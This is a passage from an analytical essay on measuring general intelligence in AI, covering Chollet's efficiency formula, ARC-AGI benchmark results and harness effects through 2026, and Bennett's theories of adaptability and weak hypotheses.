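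| B, with a long course | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |
| B, with more built in and a short course | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 |

The programs play equally well, but A scores more than 13 times as high because it reached that level with less help and had to generalize further beyond its training. The last row shows that replacing B's practice with built-in knowledge does not raise its score.

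Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate its figures for an actual system, and they depend on the choice of programming language. Whoever uses the formula also chooses the scope and the weights. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in the form of a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. That seems right. A mathematician who learned slowly and then proved a great theorem would be a difficult case for the formula, which would give them a low score unless the weights heavily favoured a high level of skill.

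### A grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published the paper with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The test is meant to limit the role of priors and experience, so that differences in skill mostly reflect differences in learning, but it doesn't calculate the formula.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, a pair looks like this, with G for green, Y for yellow and a dot for black:

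```
Before          After
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . G . . .     . . G . . .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .     . . G Y G .
. . . G . .     . . . G . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

The green squares stay where they are, and two black squares turn yellow. Both have green on all four sides, so a reasonable first guess is that any such square turns yellow. In another pair, a larger green outline surrounds a block of black squares. The entire block turns yellow, even though most of its squares touch only other black squares, so the first guess is wrong. A better guess is that yellow fills any area that green encloses. Green squares that meet only at their corners still close an outline, but an outline with a gap stays black inside. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid.

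The puzzle requires ideas such as "object" and "inside", but no language or school knowledge. Chollet takes these ideas from psychologists' work on core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space and number that people have from infancy. The solver's only experience of the puzzle's rule is a handful of examples. Other puzzles have different rules, so practice on them should help only a little. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run competitions on the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which has the same format but rules with more steps.

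For five years the test was hard for AI. The best entry in a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without a reasoning stage did poorly, no matter how much text developers trained them on. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt during the test. Some trained on the examples in each puzzle, an approach that reached 53.5% in 2024. Others, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoned at length before answering. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

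Some of that rise may reflect extensive training on similar puzzles rather than more efficient learning. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its best evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it.

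### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the keys, the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set.

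One of the public games, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player, who doesn't know this, would naturally start by pressing a key to see what moves, then find out which squares block it and what ends the level. After learning to get around, the player must still work out what happens on meeting a guard, and then how the patrols move, in order to predict where they will go next and avoid them. Each discovery may overturn a rule that had seemed to work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which the model could write and execute code and recorded these discoveries as small programs: one for the maze, one for combat and one for the patrols. Astra wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw.

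The AI's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person takes to finish the level and a is the number the AI takes. The score is capped slightly above human efficiency. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so an AI that completes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

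This comes closer to Chollet's definition than the puzzles did, because the number of actions is a rough measure of E. Players who explore blindly use many actions, while those who form a good theory of the game after a few moves need fewer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had said that the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

### The human study

The foundation needed human results for that comparison. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study that tested 458 members of the general public on the 135 games. (The technical report's count of 486 people covers all 414 candidate games.) Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. No one saw the same game twice, and everyone got the same brief prompt as the AI models. The researchers didn't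 tell participants that the study was related to AI.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people finished each game in the final set. This doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. Everyone who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 2 out of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%.

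The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it. The foundation first used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky choice could set an unreasonable standard. The median is fairer, but it still excludes everyone who gave up or ran out of time. On late levels of hard games, it reflects only the few people who got that far. The study's participants would average well below 100% if they were scored by the same formula as the models. The Decoder similarly warned at the launch that people and machines were not on the same scale.

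### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models, at 0.50%. Completing only the easy first level of every five-level game at human efficiency would have earned 6.7%, so the models were either failing most of those levels or taking far more actions than humans. These scores, and later ones unless stated otherwise, come from 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish.

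The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often correctly identified what an action did but failed to infer a general rule from it. They also mistook the games for ones from their training. After completing a level, they sometimes couldn't apply what had worked there to the next one. People who learn a game badly make similar mistakes, but the study's participants usually recovered enough to complete several levels.

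According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on July 9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24. On September 2, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's way of handling context. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on November 17.

The newest results are from the foundation's annual competition, which ended in December. Entries ran offline on limited hardware, so nobody could use the largest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. Frieder did not train the model on the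 test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context and those files.

### What the harness changes

Astra gained 37 percentage points from a change of harness alone. Other recent models show the same pattern.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

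Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the hidden reasoning that led to each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's context. Some models may do well with notes alone, but it would be odd to conclude that the others can't learn.

OpenAI had made this complaint about the earlier scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense its context. In one public game, cd82, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 completed all six with the two settings. The results for Astra also suggest that memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none",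 compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

A harness can also contain the solution. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. In Chollet's formula, such a harness adds to the priors, so part of the score is due to its designers' ideas.

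Chollet therefore separates two kinds of harness. He rejects those "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction is reasonable. It allows the Provider Adapter and excludes most of the very high scores on the public games. One of the excluded scores is the 99% that Zeng, Wang and colleagues got from unchanged models in July, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. This method may well be useful elsewhere, but anyone who designs a harness for the public games can study those games first.

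The competition shows how much the surrounding software can matter even on hidden games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53% for a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder's system scored 75.56% with the same model, though he had also compressed the model and trained it further.

The progress is still real. The best score under the Standard harness rose from 0.50% in March to 81.2% in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 under that harness. ARC Prize now publishes both results and holds that a future AGI should not need the adapter. However, testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human study, because the participants kept their memories between moves.

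### Fewer actions, larger bills

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model tends either to miss how a game works or, once it understands, to play about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

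Actions are only one of the resources a learner uses. The scoring doesn't count anything a model does between moves, so a model can think through hundreds of plans and be scored only on the one it tries. A person can plan ahead too, but has only 20 minutes or so for each game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human participants cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Allowing for failed attempts on the public games and adding the $5 bonus, a completed game cost about $35. By that estimate, Astra cost about ten times as much, though the human figure would be higher for the hidden games, which are harder.

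The gap is far larger if the human cost includes only the brain's energy. ARC Prize estimates that a brain running at 20 watts for a 90-minute session uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 0.6 cents as electricity, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra's bill is about 500,000 times that. But OpenAI's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as power, while the figure for the brain leaves out food, rent and the cost of raising the person, so the comparison of fees is fairer, though cruder.

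Whether this counts against Astra's intelligence depends on the definition. Chollet's formula counts information but not computing time, energy or money, although he suggested that a measure could include them. By this formula, a model that learns from few moves is efficient even if each move costs several dollars. Wang includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence, so he would have more reason to count this against Astra.

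### Does pretraining count as experience?

Action counts start at the first move of a game, so they leave out Astra's training, which included more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. If we count that training as experience, it seems absurd to say that Astra learns more efficiently than a person who has never read about puzzle games.

Chollet's formula does count pretraining in the denominator. If we measure from after pretraining, what the model already knows is part of its priors (P). If we measure from before, the training data is part of its experience (E). But the formula counts only information that helps with the task, so the size of the training data alone doesn't determine how much it adds. A million practice games with mazes and patrols would add a great deal, while a library of case law would add little because it contains hardly any of the information needed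 to play tu93.

Suppose a person and a model finish a new game in the same number of actions, so ARC-AGI-3 would rate them equally. Each gets 10% of the solution from playing. The person already had 20% from a lifetime of dealing with objects and obstacles, and had to work out the other 70%, so the person's score is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If the model already had 70% because its developer had trained it on similar games, it had to work out only 20%, and its score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

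The foundation tried to prevent this by making the hidden games different from the public ones and keeping them away from developers. This is a better safeguard than ARC-AGI-1 and 2 had, but developers could still train their models on a wide variety of invented games, and companies seldom disclose enough about their data for anyone to check. Astra's P is unknown, so its score on the formula can't be calculated.

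Systems with no pretraining give some idea of what learning from little experience looks like today. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time and solves roughly 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and got 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A larger model in the 2026 competition, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, according to Faisal. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of sample efficiency (how little experience a system needs to learn) if we exclude language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles.

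Efficiency within a test is therefore real, but narrower than the efficiency Chollet defined. Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game of this type from very few moves. That may be all that matters to an employer who wants a system to learn unfamiliar software. But the results are weak evidence about how efficiently Astra acquired that ability, which we would need to know to compare it with a child.

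### A test that keeps moving

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency standard on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite, reachable goal. Many human skills, such as running a school or choosing a research topic, have none of these features. The foundation also notes that it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

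Critics can reply that the standard moves whenever a machine meets it. The foundation's post on the human study said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The gap that the dataset showed has since closed, but the verdict has not changed. In July, just after GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that such low scores would seem unimportant once models had better memory, and noted that the foundation was already working on ARC-AGI-4. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* itself calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target".

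The definition of AGI hasn't changed, though; only the sample of skills has. "Any skill a human can acquire" covers far more than one test can include, so, as with Legg's test for AGI, passing is less conclusive than failing. Trying new samples is therefore legitimate, provided that something would eventually count as success. *ARC Prize 2025* describes every version of the foundation's test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and this design rule suggests what success could be. If nobody could come up with such tasks any more, the gap between humans and AI would be gone.

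ARC-AGI-4 may not follow that rule. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release it in early 2027 and that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. If members of the public can do the tasks at a test centre, the standard will not change. If the tasks require originality that few people have, a system could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still be able to learn any skill that an ordinary person can.

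## Adaptability of the whole system: software, body and environment

When ARC Prize changed the harness around the models it tested, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 swapped ranks on ARC-AGI-3. A tester could control for this dependence on the harness. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, takes such dependence as a reason to stop treating intelligence as a property of software. His definition applies to the software, the machine and their environment together.

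Bennett argues that someone who builds an AI for a purpose judges whether it has fulfilled that purpose, and that this person is part of the AI's environment. Software also does nothing until a machine runs it. He therefore writes the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware, which turns software into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which turns behaviour into success (1) or failure (0). Since a change in f₂ or f₃ can change the result, he concludes that claims about it based on f₁ alone are pointless.

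Suppose two programs, Planner and Reflex, can each steer a warehouse robot. Planner works out a new route around each obstacle, which takes 2 billion calculations. Reflex follows a simple rule for braking and turning, which takes 10 million calculations. A fast computer does 10 billion calculations a second and a slow one does 1 billion, so Planner needs 0.2 seconds on the fast computer and 2 seconds on the slow one.

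| Obstacles avoided out of 100 | Planner | Reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Fast computer, one second's warning | 98 | 85 |
| Slow computer, one second's warning | 0 | 85 |
| Slow computer, three seconds' warning | 98 | 85 |

Planner is better on the fast computer and useless on the slow one, although both programs are unchanged. In the last row, f₃ changes to a warehouse with longer sight lines, and Planner is ahead again.

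Another layer of software can have a similar effect. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve an existing open-weight model. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% without a special harness, behind Claude Fable 5's 41.8%, but scored 44.7% in a harness called Locus. The comparison doesn't include Fable 5 in Locus, so it doesn't show which model would score higher if both used that harness.

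### Computational dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) calls the usual view computational dualism, comparing it to René Descartes's dualism. Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. In Bennett's account, AI researchers have replaced the mind with software, the body with hardware and the gland with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that interprets programs. But software is only a configuration of hardware, so two computers in exactly the same state must be running the same software.

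*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) also finds a "shadow" of dualism in intelligence research. The paper keeps the idea that intelligence is computation, but removes the division between brain and body by counting analog and other kinds of computation as well as digital.

Bennett makes this criticism of both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's because both use Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the choice of reference computer. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that this choice can make almost any policy look optimal.

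The proof supports the charge less directly than the analogy suggests. The reference computer in Legg and Hutter's formula is separate from the machine the agent runs on, so it stays the same if an engineer moves the agent from a laptop to a robot. Bennett says his function notation involves "significant abuse of notation". Legg and Hutter also define an agent by its actions, so their agent could be an entire robot, including its motors. The charge fits AIXI better, since AIXI is a decision procedure with no physical form. Bennett's better objection to the two measures is that they depend on the length of a description, which changes with the language used to write it.

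### Holding the hardware constant

An engineer can compare Planner with Reflex by running both on the same computer in the same warehouse, so that any difference in the results is due to the software. The finding applies only to that computer and warehouse, but the engineer can extend it by repeating the test on ten computers. Bennett's argument therefore refutes the claim that Planner is simply better, but not the claim that it is better on hardware of a certain speed.

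For some tasks, hardware matters little. A program that sorts a list gives the same answer on any working computer with enough memory, and only the time and energy differ. Hardware matters more when there is a deadline, a body to control or a limited battery.

Chen similarly holds the body constant when comparing people with AI agents that can sense and move. Chen makes this comparison in reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that intelligence requires a body. Bennett would object that every body biases what its owner can learn and do, so we can't isolate intelligence by subtracting the body's contribution. Which comparison to make depends on the decision. Someone buying a robot needs to know how the whole machine performs, while someone choosing which program to install in it has good reason to compare the programs on the same machine.

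### Ranking systems by the tasks they complete

Bennett's replacement compares systems without a formula for a score. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and at least one more. Bennett defines a task as a purpose together with a means of fulfilling it, and a task depends on the body, the environment and the goals.

Suppose three systems complete the task sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The first is more adaptable than the second, because it does everything the second does and also task 3. The first and third can't be ranked, because the first can't do task 4 and the third can't do tasks 1 and 2. The second and third can't be ranked either, because they have no task in common.

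The problem grows with the number of tasks. With four tasks there are 16 possible sets and 120 pairs of different sets, and one set contains the other in 65 of those pairs, or 54%. With ten tasks the share is 11%, and with 20 it is 0.6%. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the share should be higher among real systems. But a single exception prevents a ranking. For example, a model that beat a chemist at every intellectual task but couldn't pick up a test tube would be neither more nor less adaptable than the chemist.

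In return, the rankings that remain in Bennett's ordering are the ones that hold under any positive weighting of the tasks. If A completes everything B does and more, A always gets the higher total. If B completes even one task that A doesn't, enough weight on that task would put B ahead.

Bennett says his definition covers both sample efficiency and energy efficiency. His earlier paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024), measured a system's performance only by the amount of data it needs.

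One way to include both is to write limits into the task, as in "learn to sort these parts from at most 50 examples, using at most 2 kilowatt-hours". Suppose system P needs 10 examples and 2 kilowatt-hours, Q needs 50 examples and 1 kilowatt-hour, and R needs 10 examples and 1 kilowatt-hour. R completes every version of the task that P or Q completes, and some that neither does, so it ranks above both. P and Q can't be ranked against each other, because P needs less data but more energy. Astra and the human players of ARC-AGI-3 are in a similar position, since Astra used fewer moves but far more energy.

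### Who chooses the tasks?

The ordering depends on which tasks are on the list. If the system that completes {1, 2} can also do a task 5 that the system ranked above it can't, that ranking no longer holds. Anyone who dislikes a ranking can therefore look for an odd task that overturns it. Adding tasks can separate two tied systems, but it can't rank two systems that each complete a task the other can't.

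In his formal papers, Bennett includes every task that a system's vocabulary can describe and treats them all as equally likely. Any other distribution, he argues, would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. But even if the environment favors no goal, some tasks are more common than others. A household robot will wash plates far more often than stack them by serial number, and a tester has good reason to care more about the washing. Equal probabilities aren't neutral either, because what counts as one task or several depends on the vocabulary.

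Bennett also treats "the purpose of a system as what it does". This avoids guessing at hidden intentions, which is useful for an organism that nobody designed. Taken literally, though, it means that no system can fail at its purpose. If a thermostat stuck at 35°C overheats a room, then overheating the room is its purpose. This view of purpose is also hard to reconcile with the argument's first premise, that whoever builds an AI for some purpose decides whether it has succeeded.

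*Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* proposes judging a system by how well it does what it's "meant to do". The thermostat fails by that standard, although someone has to say what it is for. Bennett's ordering doesn't need that phrase, because a tester can decide in advance what counts as completing each task and then check which tasks a system completes.

### Weak rules and short rules

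A system that adapts has to generalise from what it has seen, and many rules usually fit the same observations. Legg and Hutter favour the simplest rule. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) recommends the weakest, meaning the one that excludes the least beyond what the task requires.

Formally, a system has a finite vocabulary of facts that it can distinguish, and a statement is a set of facts that can be true together. If L is the set of all such statements, the weakness of a statement l is

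w(l) = |{y ∈ L : l ⊆ y}|,

the number of statements that include everything in l. It counts the ways to add detail without contradicting l. The length of l is simply the number of facts in it.

Bennett gives an example with letters, which works equally well with mushrooms. A forager knows about three of six kinds.

| Kind | Ring | Brown cap | White gills | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Edible |
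| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Edible |
| C | No | No | Yes | Poisonous |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| F | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

The rules "eat it if it has a ring" and "eat it if it has a brown cap and white gills" both allow A and B and exclude C. The ring rule is shorter, with one feature instead of two, but Bennett's method selects the cap-and-gills rule because it is weaker, in that it allows four kinds instead of two.

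His proof works by counting. Each of the three unknown kinds could be edible or not, which gives eight possibilities. A rule succeeds if it allows every edible kind. The cap-and-gills rule succeeds in the four cases where F is not edible, and the ring rule succeeds only in the one case where none of the three is edible. If all eight possibilities are equally likely, the cap-and-gills rule has a 4/8 chance of success and the ring rule has a 1/8 chance.

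A forager also needs a rule to exclude every poisonous kind. Under that condition, each of these rules is right in exactly one of the eight cases, so the weaker one has no advantage, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026), which renames weakness "freedom", states explicitly that a newer theorem does not penalise outputs that go beyond what a future task demands. It also reports that Bennett's (2025) doctoral thesis "repaired and restated" the original result. The case for weakness is therefore good where being too restrictive is the main danger, as when a robot must keep its options open, but poor where permitting the wrong thing can be fatal.

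A rule's length depends on the vocabulary used to write it. If foragers had a single word for "brown cap with white gills", both rules would be one word long. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* proves that, with no limit on the vocabulary, any rule can be as short as any other, so length does not indicate how well a rule will generalise. Bennett argues that short rules often work in practice because vocabularies are finite and natural selection favours giving short forms to versatile rules. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* independently makes the related point that proofs of mathematical guarantees for short rules rely on shortness only because there are few short strings.

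Weakness depends on the vocabulary too. Suppose a third rule, "eat it if it grows on wood", allows A, B and F. It allows three kinds and the cap-and-gills rule allows four, so the wood rule is stronger. If the forager then learns to distinguish three varieties of F, the wood rule allows five kinds and becomes the weaker of the two. Bennett's 2026 paper accepts that comparisons require one fixed language. He can reply that a system's body determines its language, whereas nothing determines the choice of reference computer. This reply helps when comparing two rules within one body, but not when comparing a person with a machine that makes different distinctions.

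### The binary-arithmetic experiment

Bennett's 2023 paper also compared weak and short rules on a small computing problem. Each item was an eight-bit string, with four bits of input and four of output, that encoded a binary addition or multiplication. If we read the input as two 2-bit numbers, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10110101. Each operation had 16 correct strings. In each trial, the program received between 4 and 14 of them and found both the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted. It then used each rule to fill in one missing bit in all 16 strings, and a rule counted as generalising only if it reproduced the complete set exactly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

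| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule generalised | Shortest rule generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The paper states that the weakest rule generalised at 110–500% of the shortest rule's rate, or 1.1 to 5 times as often. Bennett's later papers, including the 2025 survey, describe this as an improvement of 110–500%, but the improvement is actually 10–400%.

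The fivefold figure is also the least reliable, because it compares 5% with 1%, or about 13 successes with two or three in 256 trials. The result for addition with 14 examples is much better evidence, because the gap is 44 percentage points and the margins of error are only about 10 points on each side. With six examples of addition, the two methods did about equally well.

A rule had to reproduce the set exactly, so the weakest rules did not do better just by allowing everything. But the experiment covered only two operations, 16 strings and one competing method, and even when 14 of the 16 sums were given as examples, the weakest rule failed in about a third of trials. The results are reasonable evidence that the shortest rule is not always the best choice, but we can infer very little from them about learning in general.

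### Weakness in neural networks

Bennett has since applied the idea to neural networks, which tend to generalise better when training ends in a "flat" region, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the errors. Bennett's *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) argues that flatness can't be the cause, because rescaling the parameters can make a network look 100 times sharper without changing any of its predictions. Across 100 networks with the same design and training, weakness had a correlation of 0.37 with generalisation on images of handwritten digits and 0.38 on images of clothing, so it accounted for only about 14% of the variation between the networks in each case.

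Other researchers disagree about flatness. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue that networks need it to generalise. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) found that a training method that seeks flat regions could produce very flat networks that had only memorised their examples, whereas networks trained with weight decay, which keeps parameters small, went on to generalise. Both could be right, since a network might need both flatness and something else. The second result supports Bennett against the view that flatness is enough, but it is not yet evidence for weakness.

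In August 2026 Bennett reported a more direct test. He trained sets of 48 small generative models on twelve outputs, some much more common than others, then tested them on cases where all twelve were equally common. One method selected the model that had done best on the original mix. The other selected the model with the most freedom from those within 3% of that score. The second method did better in 29 of 30 trials and raised the average success rate from about 32% to 39%.

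The test was designed to favour models with a broad repertoire, and the freedom method had access to the new cases, though not their answers. The method tended to choose models trained with different settings. When Bennett compared only models with the same settings, the gain fell from 7.2 percentage points to 0.6. The gain was still positive in all 30 trials, so freedom seems to have helped a little, but most of the original gain came from the choice of settings.

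### Adaptation at every level

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and an organism, or chips, an operating system and a model. In living things, every layer adapts. Skin cells, for example, repair a cut without instructions from the brain. In today's AI systems, engineers set the lower layers before anyone uses the model, and those layers don't adapt afterward. Bennett compares these AI systems to a bureaucracy that adapts only from the top down, and living things to an army under mission command, in which commanders set the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it.

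He proves a theorem, the "Law of the Stack", that adaptability in the higher layers requires sufficient adaptability in the lower ones. How much this limits present-day AI depends on how much lower-layer adaptability is sufficient. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory without changing its circuits, so fixed chips need not prevent a system from learning a new rule. But they affect how quickly it learns and how much energy it uses. The survey similarly compares delegation to writing a program in C, which gives closer control of the machine, instead of Python. The argument is therefore more persuasive about energy use than about which tasks a machine can ever complete.

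*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* uses the same approach to set an upper limit on intelligence. To reach it, a system would need the vocabulary that permits the weakest correct rules, and would then have to choose the weakest of them. No physical system can reach this limit, because its vocabulary is finite. Bennett infers that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. "More limited" follows if the comparison is with AIXI, but "safer" doesn't, since a machine could fall far short of AIXI and still do great harm.

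### Scaling and novelty

Bennett's survey sorts ways of building intelligent systems by what they maximise: resources, simplicity or weakness. He defines an AGI as an artificial scientist and expects it to need a combination of all three approaches. Maximising resources means adding computing power, data and parameters. He writes that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will", because there are, by definition, few examples of anything novel. He accepts that scale will work eventually, but thinks the word "eventually" hides the cost.

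The argument also requires that large models need many examples to learn a new task, and their earlier training may reduce that number. Language models' early failures on ARC-AGI-1 supported Bennett's view, but Astra's near-perfect result on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the claim that large models will always struggle with novelty.

Bennett could reply that Astra isn't the kind of system he meant. The survey classes OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid because it combines a trained network with structured reasoning, and Astra also writes programs and keeps a memory between moves. This reply preserves the literal claim about GPT-4 and similar models, but makes it much less useful as a forecast, because the leading models of 2026 are large networks with these additions. The survey suggested that scaling might no longer be the easiest way forward and that simplicity and weakness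 offered better opportunities, but so far the systems that have improved most on unfamiliar games are very large models.

PostTrainBench scores also rose quickly. Import AI reports 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 at the benchmark's introduction in March 2026, and Fable 5 had reached 41.8% by August. These results are weaker evidence about novelty than the game results, because researchers have published extensively on improving a model after its initial training. The scores also don't show how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better methods.

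Blaise Agüera y Arcas takes nearly the opposite view to Bennett's. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he thinks prediction may be the whole story of intelligence, and came to believe that "bigger really was better" in computing and that size might be the key to AGI. The recent scores fit this view better than Bennett's, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because developers added reasoning and memory at the same time.

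Bennett's claim that sample and energy efficiency are now the bottlenecks has held up better. Astra used few moves, but it was not economical in training data or running costs. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), published a month before ARC-AGI-3, also supports him on biology. It describes the flexibility of living things as "largely unparalleled" in current AI, and that flexibility includes reaching a goal by a new route after their own parts have changed. ARC-AGI-3 changes the game but not the system playing it. To test the adaptability Bennett has in mind, an examiner would also have to remove some of the system's memory or alter its controls halfway through, and see whether it could still finish.

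## AGI as an artificial scientist

Bennett's 2025 survey defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system can "prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments". Changing a game's rules or a player's controls also tests adaptation, but the examiner still picks the task and knows that it has a solution. A scientist often has to find a worthwhile question without knowing whether anyone can answer it.

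The idea of AGI as an artificial scientist goes back to *The Artificial Scientist* (2022), in which Bennett and Maruyama tried to define what someone would need to build one. They compared three traditions in AGI research. Logicists build systems that reason with explicit rules. Emergentists expect intelligence to arise from many simple parts, as in a neural network. Universalists begin with a general mathematical theory of intelligence, such as AIXI. They concluded that building an artificial scientist would require a unified or hybrid approach.

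### What the job requires

Bennett lists five requirements: autonomy, agency, motives, and the ability to learn cause and effect and to balance exploring against using what is already known. Suppose a system runs a greenhouse with 40 tomato plants, and the owner has asked only for better harvests. The 20 plants near the heater yield 2 kg each, and the other 20 yield 3 kg. A fungus also threatens two plants.

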